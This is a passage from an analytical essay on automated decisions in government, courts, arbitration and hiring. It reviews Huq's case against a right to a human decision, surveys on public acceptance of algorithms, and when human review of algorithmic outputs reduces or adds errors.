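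The claim about emotion is the weaker part of the case. Resentment and boredom are emotions too, and courts try to keep them out of verdicts. Moral questions also don't always need a new answer each time. When legislators set a parking fine, they make a moral judgement about how much the offence matters, once for everybody. But somebody has to make the moral choice, and a developer who picks an algorithm's target and cut-off may be making it without the authority to do so.

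### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, considers whether any of these norms could justify a legal right to a human decision, which European data protection law already grants in some form. People design every model, so such a right must require more than some human involvement. Huq takes it to mean that a person exercises judgement after the machine has classified the case, and examines four possible grounds for such a right in decisions by the state.

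**Accuracy.** Huq finds that machines often make fewer mistakes than people at tasks both can do. American courts recognise a right to a process that keeps errors at an acceptable level, not to a correct decision in every case. Huq regards it as a serious problem of equality if a model's errors fall mainly on one group, but handing the decision back to people who make more errors doesn't solve that problem.

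Huq doubts that people's participation in decisions about them has much value apart from its results. Most criminal defendants take part through a lawyer, and even those who represent themselves have to follow rules they may barely understand. A hurried official who goes through a welfare claimant's failings may humiliate the claimant more than an impersonal machine would. The wish for human contact may be a habit that the next generation won't share. Huq admits to having no complete answer to Allan's argument that a legitimate state must involve each person in its decisions, but doesn't find it compelling.

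The harder case is someone with a relevant fact that the machine lacks. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who had applied for federal housing assistance, and the mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it. Huq replies that a right to human review would also bring appeals from people whom the machine had rightly refused, some of them with false stories. Wealth and education might determine who appealed. If eligibility depends on a fixed list of facts, anything else an applicant wants to add is irrelevant, and if the model lacks an important fact, adding it for everybody is better than correcting one case at a time.

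This reply depends on how often the reviewer overturns correct refusals, as some invented figures show. Suppose that 100 applicants whom the machine wrongly refused and 400 whom it rightly refused all appeal, and that the reviewer corrects 80 of the 100 mistakes. If the reviewer also overturns 40 of the 400 correct refusals, the appeals remove 40 errors overall. If the reviewer overturns 100 of them, the appeals add 20 errors.

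As with bail, though, the severity of the errors matters as well as their number. If a wrongful refusal is five times as bad as an undeserved grant, the appeals prevent 400 units of harm and cause 100, so they are worthwhile even though they add errors. But where the number of homes is fixed, an undeserved grant may deprive another family of a home. The two errors are then about equally bad, and Huq's objection holds.

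Perhaps the state ought to act on reasons and treat people as individuals, whatever the outcome. Huq replies that officials often give no reasons, as when the Supreme Court declines to hear a case without explaining why, and that a model's designers build their reasons into it when they choose the data and features. This reply seems inadequate, because the designers' reasons explain why the model works as it does, but a claimant who has been refused wants to know what in their own case led to the refusal.

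Huq makes a partial concession on individual treatment, using an example adapted from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. A friend who sees blue on the screen has evidence that depends on the actual colour, while the absent owner, who knows only the odds, does not. If courts punished people on odds alone, punishment would deter less, because the risk of it would no longer depend on what a person did.

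Huq regards deterrence as the state's interest, not the individual's, and adds that most official algorithms predict the future instead of establishing past facts. But someone fined because nine-tenths of people like them broke a rule surely has a complaint too, since they couldn't have avoided the fine by obeying it.

**Effects on society.** Officials may use their powers more often when decisions take little effort, and organisations with the most data may gain power over everyone else. The law may also develop more slowly if judges have fewer occasions to reconsider it. Huq sympathises with these worries, but doubts that individuals acting separately could do much about them by asking for a human to decide. Audits and direct limits on concentrated power seem more promising.

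Huq proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead of a right to a human decision. At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the industry's common performance standards. It should also respect due process, privacy and equality, though Huq leaves most of the detail to later work. Under this right, Taylor could complain that the background check was a bad system, but not simply that it was wrong about her.

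Huq would still keep machines out of decisions where there is too little data or nothing measurable to predict, a criticism made of tools that rate teachers. Huq would also keep them out of decisions that involve an ethical judgement, as many trials do.

### How much do the exceptions cover?

In *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review, University of Pennsylvania law professor Cary Coglianese endorses Huq's argument and suggests that people may eventually call for a right to machine decisions, which Lobel already advocates. Coglianese's evidence includes eBay's automated tool for settling disputes between buyers and sellers. Customers who have used it are apparently more likely to return than those who never had a dispute.

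This may only show that frequent traders have more disputes, and a quarrel over a parcel is very different from a refusal of housing. Coglianese is more persuasive about delay. A claimant who has waited two years for an overloaded agency might gladly let an algorithm decide if the answer came this week.

Solove and Matsumi cite Huq in support of keeping machines away from ethical judgements. They differ from Huq mainly in how many decisions they think involve such judgements. Huq considers welfare, hiring and the predictive parts of bail and sentencing suitable for machines, while Solove and Matsumi see moral considerations in decisions about people generally.

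Separating the stages of a decision removes some of this disagreement. Estimating how likely a defendant is to miss a court date is part of the analysis stage, and the estimate can be more or less accurate. Deciding how high that risk must be to justify jail is part of the choosing stage, and data cannot settle it.

Huq's exceptions also reflect the technology of 2020, when the typical model needed a measured outcome to predict. Language models can now read a statement in a person's own words, including facts that a form has no field for, and draft a reasoned decision. This makes an automated hearing more realistic, although without a measured outcome it is still hard to check how often the drafts are right. Limits on automation that rest on authority or accountability will last longer than limits that rest on what machines can't yet do, because better models don't give anyone the authority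 to use them or make anyone answer for the results.

### Norms that are only habits, or worse

Huq recounts that in 2018 Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure and stopped using a highly effective model for finding defective water pipes. The city went back to human judgement, which had a far lower success rate. The community's preference was genuine, but some households presumably kept their defective pipes for longer because of it.

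Norms can also protect the people who already make the decisions. Huq mentions a nursing union that urged patients to insist on human medical judgement, and a judge who warned that technology couldn't replace the experience of judges. Both may have been right, but neither was neutral. Some norms about who may decide have also been plainly unjust. For much of American history, a strong social norm reserved jury service for men.

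Surveys can show how many people hold a norm, but not whether it deserves to be followed. To judge that, it helps to look at whom the norm protects and whom it burdens. The norm of granting a hearing chiefly protects the person the decision is about and usually burdens the institution, which counts in its favour. The custom of letting interviewers trust their instincts about who will fit in protects the interviewers' freedom, and it harms rejected candidates if those instincts favour people like the interviewers.

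Even a norm that is only a habit deserves some weight, because institutions need people to accept their decisions. But it justifies only giving notice and introducing the change gradually, and only until people are used to the new system.

### Does consent make a difference?

Someone who has agreed to an automated decision has less reason to complain that no human made it. Arbitration is a good test of this because the parties agree to let a private decider settle their dispute instead of a court. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that administers such cases, released an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that depend only on documents. According to the association's announcement, *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), parties have to opt in; otherwise, their case follows the traditional process.

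The process is less automated than its name suggests. The software summarises the case and both parties check the summary. According to the law firm Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026), a human arbitrator then directs the software to produce a legal analysis and a draft award, revises the draft, issues the decision and is responsible for it. The American Arbitration Association's fact sheet (2025) says the AI does not decide cases on its own.

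This is about level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, though it is less certain how much of a check the human approval provides. Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?* notes that the association had published no firm guidance on how thoroughly the arbitrator must review the submissions and the award.

The process follows other norms besides consent. The parties get a limited hearing when they check the summary, and a named person answers for the award. According to Dechert, the association also considers the tool unsuitable for disputes with live witnesses or complex facts. Demand has still been modest. *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reports that the AI arbitrator had not issued its first award as of March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it.

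Consent counts for most when people have a real alternative and give up only their own protections. Two building firms with lawyers can usually meet both conditions. A job applicant who must either accept automated screening or not apply has no real alternative, and a criminal defendant can't waive the public's interest in who has the authority to punish.

Parties who agree to arbitration also haven't agreed to let software decide. When they appoint a human arbitrator, they expect that person's judgement, and may feel cheated if a program supplied most of it. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports an apparently novel Canadian decision that set aside an award for over-reliance on AI. It is unclear how much reliance is too much, or how a losing party could detect over-reliance in an award with no obvious errors.

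## What do people accept from algorithms, and how much does the setting matter?

Strong social norms are shared expectations, so researchers can look for them by asking people, often through a vignette experiment. They write several versions of a short description of a decision, changing details such as who makes it, and randomly assign people to read and rate them. Because the assignment is random, a large enough difference in average ratings can be attributed to the details that changed.

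### A human decision with a machine's help

In *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022) gave 1,598 Americans three such descriptions. In the first, the police decide whether to search everyone in a small area for weapons. In the second, a school board chooses applicants, and in the third, an immigration officer decides where to place refugees. Each participant read about the same kind of decider in all three settings and rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

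| Who decides | Policing | School admissions | Refugee placement | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human alone | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 | 4.89 |
| A human with an algorithm, who always analyses the case too | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 | 5.20 |
| A human who usually relies on the algorithm alone | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 | 4.84 |
| An algorithm that nobody can override | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 | 4.64 |

In every setting, people gave the highest rating to a human who used the algorithm but also did a full analysis, and the lowest to the algorithm alone, although in policing the algorithm scored nearly the same as the human officer. The best and worst procedures differed by only about half a point, and even full automation scored above the midpoint of 4. The participants came from MTurk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and 63% of them were men, so the comparison between procedures is more reliable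 than the absolute scores.

Overall, participants rated a human who usually just follows the algorithm about as highly as a human working alone (third row of the table). They apparently value having somebody who could step in, even if that person seldom does. This is the most awkward result in the table for anyone who wants to base rules on public opinion, because it suggests that public disapproval won't do much to stop employers from calling a tool "decision support" when nobody is meaningfully involved.

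*Humans versus machines* (Kern, Gerdon and colleagues, 2022) used a better sample. It collected fairness ratings from 3,930 people in a German survey panel whose organisers recruit at random and lend computers to those without one. The vignettes covered bank products, hiring and dismissal, early release from prison, and support for the unemployed. In each setting, a program either decided alone, recommended a decision to an employee, or only supplied information. Every vignette involved a program, so the experiment didn't measure what Germans think of purely human decisions.

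On average, respondents rated a program's recommendation followed by a human decision about as fair as a mainly human decision, and both as fairer than a decision by the program alone. They objected to full automation most in the job and prison vignettes. In banking, they preferred a recommendation followed by a human decision to a mainly human decision.

Kern and colleagues also varied what data the program used and what the decision was for. Ratings fell when the program used information about the person from the internet. For jobs and unemployment support, people thought it fairer to use these systems to help someone than to take something away. Putting a human in charge of a hiring system therefore addresses one objection, but not the objection to using applicants' information from the internet.

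Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, covered many more settings in much less depth. They listed 100 tasks, from medical diagnosis to housework, and collected 992 answers from American MTurk workers, about ten per task. Participants chose between no AI, a human leading with AI help, an AI leading with human help, and full automation. The most common choice was a human leading with AI help. No task's average answer was closest to full automation.

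Lubars and Tan also tested which features of a task correlated with these choices. The strongest correlations were with trust in the AI's ability and in its alignment with the person's interests. People wanted less automation for tasks that need social skills or creativity. But the measures of risk, which included how much harm a failure would do, did not correlate significantly, in the statistical sense, with the preferred level of automation. A survey of this size could have missed a weak relationship, but it should have detected a strong public norm of automating less as the stakes rise.

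### Experiments in which the algorithm does better

*Implications of AI (Un-)Fairness in Higher Education Admissions* (Marcinkowski, Kieslich and colleagues, 2020) found the opposite preference among 304 students at a German university. The students read how committees fill places on oversubscribed courses and how an AI system could do it instead, then rated both from 1 to 5. The algorithm scored 3.42 for the fairness of the selection, compared with 2.97 for the committee. The gap was wider on whether the procedure was unbiased, where the algorithm scored 4.16 and the committee 2.36.

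In an experiment by Araujo and colleagues, which Hermstrüwer and Langenbach summarise, people generally thought algorithms and humans about equally fair. But they thought algorithms fairer than humans for decisions with severe consequences, such as a prosecutor's decision to bring criminal charges, as opposed to minor ones, such as a parking fine.

In *Worse Than Human?* (2021), the legal scholars Derek Bambauer and Michael Risch asked people to choose between a human and an algorithm as the decider, instead of rating one. People chose the algorithm more often when it was cheaper or paid more than when it offered the same terms as the human. So some people who would otherwise choose a human will switch for a better deal, and their preference looks more like an ordinary taste than a norm. But as the stakes rose, more people chose the human, the reverse of what Araujo and colleagues found.

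Acceptance also depends on the outcome. Across the six experiments in *For Me or Against Me?*, people thought an AI fairer than a human when the decision went against them, because they saw the AI as unemotional. The effect weakened when the researchers drew attention to bias in AI. Somebody who has just lost a job may be relieved that nobody's dislike was behind the decision, although Solove and Matsumi consider the lack of emotion a defect in a machine that judges people.

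### Why the results differ

The setting can't be the whole explanation, because two of these experiments got opposite results for admissions. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants rated a human school board 5.15 and an algorithm 4.70, while Marcinkowski and colleagues' students preferred the algorithm to the committee.

Part of the disagreement is probably due to wording. The students preferred the algorithm by 1.80 points when asked about bias, but by only 0.45 when asked about fairness. Somebody can consistently believe that an algorithm is unbiased but still unfair, for instance because it ignores an illness that affected an applicant's exam results. The students also rated both deciders one after the other, which invites comparison, whereas each American participant saw only one kind. The American participants also read in their vignette that nobody could override the algorithm, which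 may have put them off.

People compare an algorithm with whoever would otherwise decide, and they trust some deciders more than others. In Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's results, a human deciding alone scores 0.64 points higher in school admissions than in policing, while an algorithm deciding alone scores only 0.20 points higher. The algorithm ties with the police officer mainly because people rate the officer lower than the human who decides school admissions. The researchers suggest that police violence, including the murder of George Floyd in 2020, may have reduced trust in the police.

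Hermstrüwer and Langenbach also describe Miller and Keiser's (2021) experiment on traffic policing. Black participants preferred automated red-light cameras to a police officer when a picture suggested that the local force had few Black officers. The same people might well have preferred the officer in a town whose police they trusted.

A more recent experiment fits this explanation. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues, 2026), 777 people in the United States each considered one of four decisions and rated how acceptable it would be for humans or an automated system to make it. The table shows the share who rated each at least somewhat acceptable.

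| Decision | Human decision | Automated decision | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 75.8% | 44.3% | 31.5 |
| Mortgage | 72.5% | 46.2% | 26.3 |
| Prison sentence | 45.7% | 32.9% | 12.8 |
| Health insurance | 49.0% | 48.0% | 1.0 |

Again, acceptability depends more on the setting for human decisions, where it varies by about 30 percentage points, than for automated ones, where it varies by about 15. Automated sentencing is the least acceptable of the automated decisions, as one would expect if people resisted automation when liberty is at stake. But people also disliked human sentencing, so the gap in acceptability between human and automated decisions is smaller for sentencing than for mortgage lending. This smaller gap doesn't mean that Americans mind automated sentencing less than automated lending.

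The sentencing scenario was also unusual because a company decided whether the sentence would be long or short, and the human alternative to the algorithm was the company's employees. Many people would presumably accept a judge more readily than an employee of a private firm, so using a judge could widen the gap between acceptance of humans and algorithms. That may be one reason why Kern and colleagues found especially strong resistance to full automation when they asked about early release from prison.

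**Expected accuracy.** To test whether people dislike automated decisions because they expect more mistakes, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach also asked participants how accurate each procedure would be. Participants expected about the same accuracy from a human alone (4.90 out of 7) as from an algorithm alone (4.83). When the researchers adjusted for these expectations, a human working with an algorithm lost much of its advantage, so people seem to like that combination largely because they expect it to be more accurate. But the algorithm alone still scored lower than the human alone, by about as much as before.

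This is some evidence that people care about norms other than accuracy, but it isn't conclusive. People who expect equal accuracy on average may still expect the machine to make worse mistakes, or to make its mistakes about people like themselves. A stronger test would tell participants each decider's actual error rate and vary it at random.

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) summarises experiments in which people become less willing to rely on an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it still does better than humans. This is the best-known explanation for resistance to algorithms, and Dietvorst and colleagues named it algorithm aversion in 2015. Other researchers have found algorithm appreciation, in which people give more weight to advice from an algorithm than to the same kind of advice from a person.

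The two findings are compatible, because people can trust an algorithm at first and lose that trust when it fails. But people in a vignette experiment haven't seen the algorithm do anything, so aversion in this strict sense can't explain their ratings unless they are thinking of failures they have read about. Aversion does suggest that ratings collected before a system is introduced may be too favourable. Students who welcome an admissions algorithm in a survey could stop supporting it after one well-publicised mistake, even if the admissions committee used to make more mistakes.

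**The kind of task.** According to Wheeler and colleagues, people also rely less on algorithms for tasks they consider subjective, and patients resist medical AI partly because they fear it will neglect their particular circumstances. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach describe similar views in experiments by Nagtegaal (2021), where public employees thought humans were fairer at complex tasks that are hard to quantify and algorithms were fairer at simple ones.

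This may partly reflect the difference between a fixed rule and a learned model. A red-light camera applies a rule that everyone knows. So does software that checks whether an applicant has the required degree, a task that one of Bosri and colleagues' participants named as suitable for automation. German universities fill most of their restricted places by school grades, so Marcinkowski and colleagues' students may have pictured a machine applying a familiar rule impartially. The American vignette described a prediction of who would graduate, which is much closer to what a learned model does. This explanation is plausible but untested, because none of these experiments compared a published cut-off with a learned model for the same decision, and Hermstrüwer and Langenbach deliberately left the workings of their algorithm vague.

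**Moral trade-offs.** Dietvorst and Bartels (2022), in *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs*, argue that people expect an algorithm to pick whatever produces the best total result. People welcome this when the task is to find the fastest route, but object when the decision weighs one person's interests against another's, because they think some considerations, such as what a person deserves, shouldn't be traded away for a better total.

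This would help explain why people can still prefer a human when an algorithm is equally accurate. It also matches what people write when researchers let them explain their views. The title of Bosri and colleagues' paper is a comment on automated sentencing by a participant who objected that a record of past behaviour shouldn't determine what happens to someone. A more accurate prediction wouldn't answer that objection. Other participants in the same experiment worried that a human's decision might depend on the employee's mood, or on whether a relative had been the victim of a crime.

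### Have more capable systems changed people's minds?

Most of these experiments predate AI agents, which can plan and carry out a whole task for a user. Wheeler and colleagues studied 45 possible uses of such agents in nine areas of life. They asked each of 289 American adults, all of whom had already used AI, about one use from every area, so they could compare the same person's answers about, say, travel and mental health.

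People were most willing to hand communication and travel tasks to an AI agent, and least willing to hand over mental health, physical health and professional work. They wanted more automation when they trusted the agent, had used AI for the task before or expected to save money. They wanted less when they thought automation would take away some of the fulfilment of doing the task themselves. Privacy worries made no difference after accounting for the other factors. In their written answers, many were happy for the agent to do most of the work as long as a person stayed involved, supervised it or had the final say.

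This is close to what Lubars and Tan found in 2019, although agents can do far more than AI could then. Trust is again among the best predictors, and people still prefer help to replacement. The two surveys used different questions and samples, so they can't show that attitudes have stayed the same, but they show no sign of a rush towards full automation.

Both surveys are weaker evidence about algorithms used by employers and courts, because they mostly ask people about tasks they would hand over themselves. A traveller who dislikes the agent's choice of flight can change the booking or stop using the agent, but people judged by an employer or court don't choose the system and usually can't switch it off. The fulfilment of doing a task oneself is also irrelevant to them, since a job applicant wouldn't do the recruiter's work anyway.

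### What acceptance is evidence of

These experiments measure acceptance, but an average rating doesn't show how much people agree. A procedure averages 4 out of 7 if everyone gives it a 4, or if half give it a 1 and half a 7. Only the first result would suggest a shared expectation. Lubars and Tan found little agreement about individual tasks, especially when people imagined doing the task themselves. Cleaning the house and breaking up with a romantic partner were among the most contentious. Researchers looking for strong norms should therefore report how widely the answers vary. They should also ask people what they think others expect, because a preference isn't a norm unless people expect others to respect it.

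The average can also hide the views of the people most at risk. Bosri and colleagues found that members of minority groups were less willing than others to accept automated sentencing, although the statistical evidence was weak.

Acceptance also changes with events. *Challenges of Data-Driven Technologies for Social Inequality and Privacy* (Gerdon, 2024) describes a survey in which Germans became clearly more willing to let others use health data between July 2019 and the first peak of the pandemic in spring 2020. Attitudes to location and energy data did not shift in the same way. Gerdon concludes that public approval at one moment does not give permanent permission. An agency that relies on a five-year-old survey may be following a norm that no longer exists, or missing a new one.

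Acceptance still matters. Marcinkowski and colleagues asked the students in their study to imagine that an algorithm had rejected them, and those who thought its selections unfair were more willing to protest. Widespread resistance is also a reason to look for a good argument behind it, since people may have noticed something the designers missed. But a norm's authority depends on that argument and on whom the norm protects. Gerdon likewise treats public acceptance as only one part of an ethical evaluation.

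Another part of Bosri and colleagues' experiment shows why. They asked people to choose between more accurate systems and less biased ones, and described the bias as favouring brunettes. In the sentencing scenario, 80% chose one of the two more accurate systems and so accepted moderate or strong bias. The share was 78% for insurance, 75% for mortgages and 68% for hiring. When people had to choose between less bias and a lower risk of revealing whose sensitive data had trained the system, most chose less bias for sentencing and hiring, but the lower privacy risk for mortgages and insurance.

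Some participants may have accepted the bias because hair colour seemed a harmless example, and they might have answered differently about race. But even if 80% would accept a sentencing system that strongly favoured one race, that would not weaken the complaint of a defendant from another race.

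## Does a human reviewer improve an algorithm's decisions?

Organisations that want to make a decision less automated usually add a human reviewer. The reviewer will correct some of the algorithm's mistakes but will also overturn some correct outputs, so the decisions become more accurate only if the corrections outnumber the errors the reviewer introduces.

### When review lowers the error rate

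Suppose that an algorithm answers yes or no and is wrong in a share m of cases. A reviewer checks every output, corrects a share c of the wrong ones and spoils a share s of the right ones. The mistakes that the reviewer misses make up m(1 − c) of all cases, and the spoiled outputs make up (1 − m)s. The error rate after review is therefore

m(1 − c) + (1 − m)s.

Review helps only if this is less than m. Subtracting m(1 − c) from both sides leaves (1 − m)s < mc, and dividing by ms gives the condition

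c / s > (1 − m) / m.

If the machine is wrong in 10% of cases, the right-hand side is 9. The reviewer then has to be more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a right one, because there are nine right outputs for every wrong one. The table shows results for two invented reviewers who each check 1,000 cases, 100 of which the machine gets wrong.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
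| Share of wrong outputs corrected (c) | 30% | 60% |
| Share of right outputs spoiled (s) | 5% | 2% |
| Wrong outputs corrected, out of 100 | 30 | 60 |
| Right outputs spoiled, out of 900 | 45 | 18 |
| Total overrides | 75 | 78 |
| Error rate after review | 11.5% | 5.8% |

Reviewer A makes the decisions worse. Reviewer B reduces the error rate by 4.2 percentage points, which is about the improvement assumed earlier to calculate when a $20 review is worth paying for.

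The two reviewers override the algorithm almost equally often, so an office can't tell a good reviewer from a bad one by counting overrides. Yet Green (2022) notes in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that several regulatory guidance documents treat a decision as solely automated if the human agrees with the algorithm too often. A reviewer could pass that test by overriding the algorithm at random. For yes-or-no decisions, the condition above means that more than half of the overrides must be right. About 77% of B's overrides are right, compared with only 40% of A's.

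A more accurate machine makes the condition harder to meet:

| Machine's error rate (m) | c / s must be more than | If the reviewer spoils 2% of right outputs, they must correct more than |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2% of wrong outputs |
| 25% | 3 | 6% |
| 10% | 9 | 18% |
| 2% | 49 | 98% |

If the supplier improves the software until it is wrong in only 2% of cases, and Reviewer B carries on as before, B now raises the error rate to about 2.8%.

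A reviewer who ignores the algorithm's output replaces its error rate with their own, which helps only if they are more accurate. If the algorithm is more accurate, the reviewer has to know which of its outputs to distrust in order to improve its decisions.

### What happens in experiments

People often seem to lack that skill. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled the results of 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and an AI did separately and together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

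On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. When people were better than the AI, adding its advice improved their results by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding people made the results 0.54 worse than the AI's own. So an agency that relies on caseworkers can reasonably expect an algorithm's advice to help them, but if the algorithm already decides better than they do, having them review its decisions will probably lead to more mistakes.

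Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one team's experiments, which used the same screen design, participant pool and level of AI accuracy for different tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI was wrong in 27 of every 100 cases in both tasks, so human review would reduce errors only if c / s was more than 2.7. With the birds, errors fell from 27 to 10, so people corrected at least 17 of the AI's errors. With the hotel reviews, errors rose to 31, so people introduced more errors than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust a machine that does it.

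These results may understate how much reviewers help in real offices. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes research on oversight for consisting mostly of theory or controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. A caseworker can call a claimant and get information the algorithm lacked, which few laboratory participants can do. On the other hand, the experiments predate today's models. If algorithms now outperform people at more tasks, adding a reviewer is likely to do harm in more cases.

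### Following too much and overriding too much

Automation bias lowers c, because a reviewer who trusts the machine won't correct it. Green notes that automation bias also includes errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system didn't alert them.

Expertise doesn't prevent automation bias, and training only reduces it. The EU's data protection supervisor, in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists became much less accurate, however experienced they were. Green describes London police officers who used live facial recognition and judged its matches correct three times as often as they were.

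Reviewers who override too freely raise s instead. American judges, for example, often depart from risk scores to detain people whose scores were low enough for release. A reviewer can also make both mistakes, following some bad advice and rejecting some good advice.

Something like this happened in an experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, described in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and play a game that showed how much of a loan they would repay. They then trained models to predict the results. The "generic" models used gender and nationality among other facts and strongly favoured men, while the "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

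In the summer of 2023, 1,411 personnel and banking professionals each looked at 12 pairs of these applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. Some chose unaided, some with advice from a fair model and some with advice from a generic one. The researchers told those who got advice which kind of model it came from, and warned the generic model's users that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The professionals followed both models equally often, so their oversight didn't prevent the generic model's discrimination. The fair model reduced bias by gender but not by nationality, because people also overrode it to suit their own preferences. The EU Policy Lab (2025), the European Commission unit that summarised the work, concludes that human oversight may even perpetuate discrimination.

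Automation bias may not be the whole explanation, because some of the professionals may have knowingly accepted discrimination in return for better predictions. They earned more if they chose applicants who performed well, and in the researchers' checks the generic models were right about 91% of the time, compared with 85% for the fair ones. In later interviews, participants put their company's interests above their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the algorithm. If they would behave the same way at work, an employer who wants reviewers to prevent discrimination has to tell them so and stop rewarding decisions that discriminate.

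### Monitoring and the loss of skill

Reviewers can also get worse with time. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), on which Green draws, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge considered people who supervise automated industrial processes. Companies automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that the machine does it properly. But operators lose skills they don't use, and they learn to diagnose faults only by doing the work and seeing the results. Bainbridge added that even highly motivated people can't keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour.

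An office reviewer has the same problem. If a machine is wrong in 2% of cases, someone who checks 40 files a day will see fewer than one mistake a day on average, and will rarely find out about the ones they miss. So as the machine improves, c is likely to fall while the condition for useful review gets stricter.

But complacent reviewers also spoil fewer correct outputs. A reviewer who approves everything has a c and an s of zero, so the error rate doesn't change. The review wastes money and gives false reassurance, but it doesn't add mistakes. If an office responds by telling its reviewers to disagree more often, without making them better at judging when to disagree, they may add more mistakes than they correct.

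Practice should slow the loss of skill. Green reports some success with asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training reviewers on cases where the system is known to be wrong. An office could also mix old cases with known answers into reviewers' daily work, some with a wrong output and some with a right one. It could then estimate both c and s, and stop reviewing if the condition failed.

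Scoring a reviewer's decisions requires knowing the right answer. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems partly to protect fundamental rights, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains why that protection is hard to measure. A hiring system can meet its supplier's statistical definition of fairness and still break European discrimination law, which has relied more on context and judges' intuition than on statistics. If lawyers would disagree about whether a rejection was discriminatory, it is hard to prove that the machine unduly influenced the reviewer who approved it.

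### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Governments have mostly assumed that human review works. Green examined 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, but agencies can get around this by having someone approve each output. Another 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, although officials often use it badly. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely. They suggest that reviewers should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand it and consider all the relevant information, but Green concludes from the evidence that these conditions are either very hard to achieve or don't improve decisions.

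Green also objects that a promise of human review makes it easier to adopt a bad algorithm and to avoid blame for it. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for being objective and precise, then answered critics by calling it only a second opinion. When Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a faulty facial recognition match, the police chief and the three companies behind the system blamed the people using it, though the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

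Human review helps most when an algorithm is very inaccurate, but that is also when an agency has the least justification for using the algorithm. Michigan used a system called MiDAS to look for fraud in unemployment claims. According to Huq's Psyche essay *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, about 85% of the 40,195 claims that the system alone marked as fraudulent between 2013 and 2015 were not fraudulent. When people worked with the system, about 44% of the fraud findings were false. The comparison is rough because people may have handled different kinds of claim. Even if human involvement explains the whole difference, nearly half of those findings were still wrong, and Michigan imposed large penalties for fraud. Green recommends fixing the algorithm in such cases or no longer using it.

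Green goes too far in concluding that people can't oversee algorithms reliably. The bird experiment is a counterexample, and Green cites another in an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors. The evidence does justify asking an agency to show that its own reviewers can oversee its algorithm reliably.

### Review before the decision takes effect

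The EU's data protection supervisor thinks oversight matters most while a system is running, because a reviewer can still stop a harmful output before it takes effect. But the condition above is harder to meet if the reviewer has to read every file than if the software sends them only doubtful cases. Suppose a machine is wrong in 2% of all cases but in 30% of those it marks as doubtful. A reviewer who reads only the doubtful cases needs a c / s above 2.3, compared with 49 for someone who reads everything.

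The EDPS recommends this for welfare claims, for example when income records conflict with what the claimant declared. It also warns that systems are often bad at detecting their own limits. If a system assigns high confidence to a wrong decision, no one will review the case.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a system for America's food-benefit programme in which software flags likely errors in case files and reviewers try to correct them. The results suggest that weak reviewers do as much damage as weak software. When people check only flagged cases, 17 jurisdictions meet a target if the software finds 80% of the errors it is able to detect and reviewers correct only 60% of the real errors it flags. The number is also 17 if the two percentages are swapped. Keeping some ordinary review of unflagged cases raises the totals to 24 and 25 respectively, because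 people then find errors that the software missed.

Reviewers also need suitable working conditions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that they know they may override the system, and that doing so not hurt their careers in an office that measures speed. It also recommends showing them how confident the system is and what drove its output. However, Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither confidence levels nor explanations made a significant difference on average, and Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. An employer would probably do better to start by giving reviewers enough time and the authority to override the system than by showing them more information.

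### Appeal afterwards

Appeals also reduce the number of cases that a person has to review, but the people affected by the decisions select the cases. This can work very well. Suppose that a machine refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and that half of the wrongly refused and a tenth of the rightly refused appeal. The reviewer then sees 50 wrong refusals and 90 right ones, so c / s only has to be more than 1.8 for review to help. Even Reviewer A, who did harm when reading every file, would now correct 15 mistakes and add four or five.

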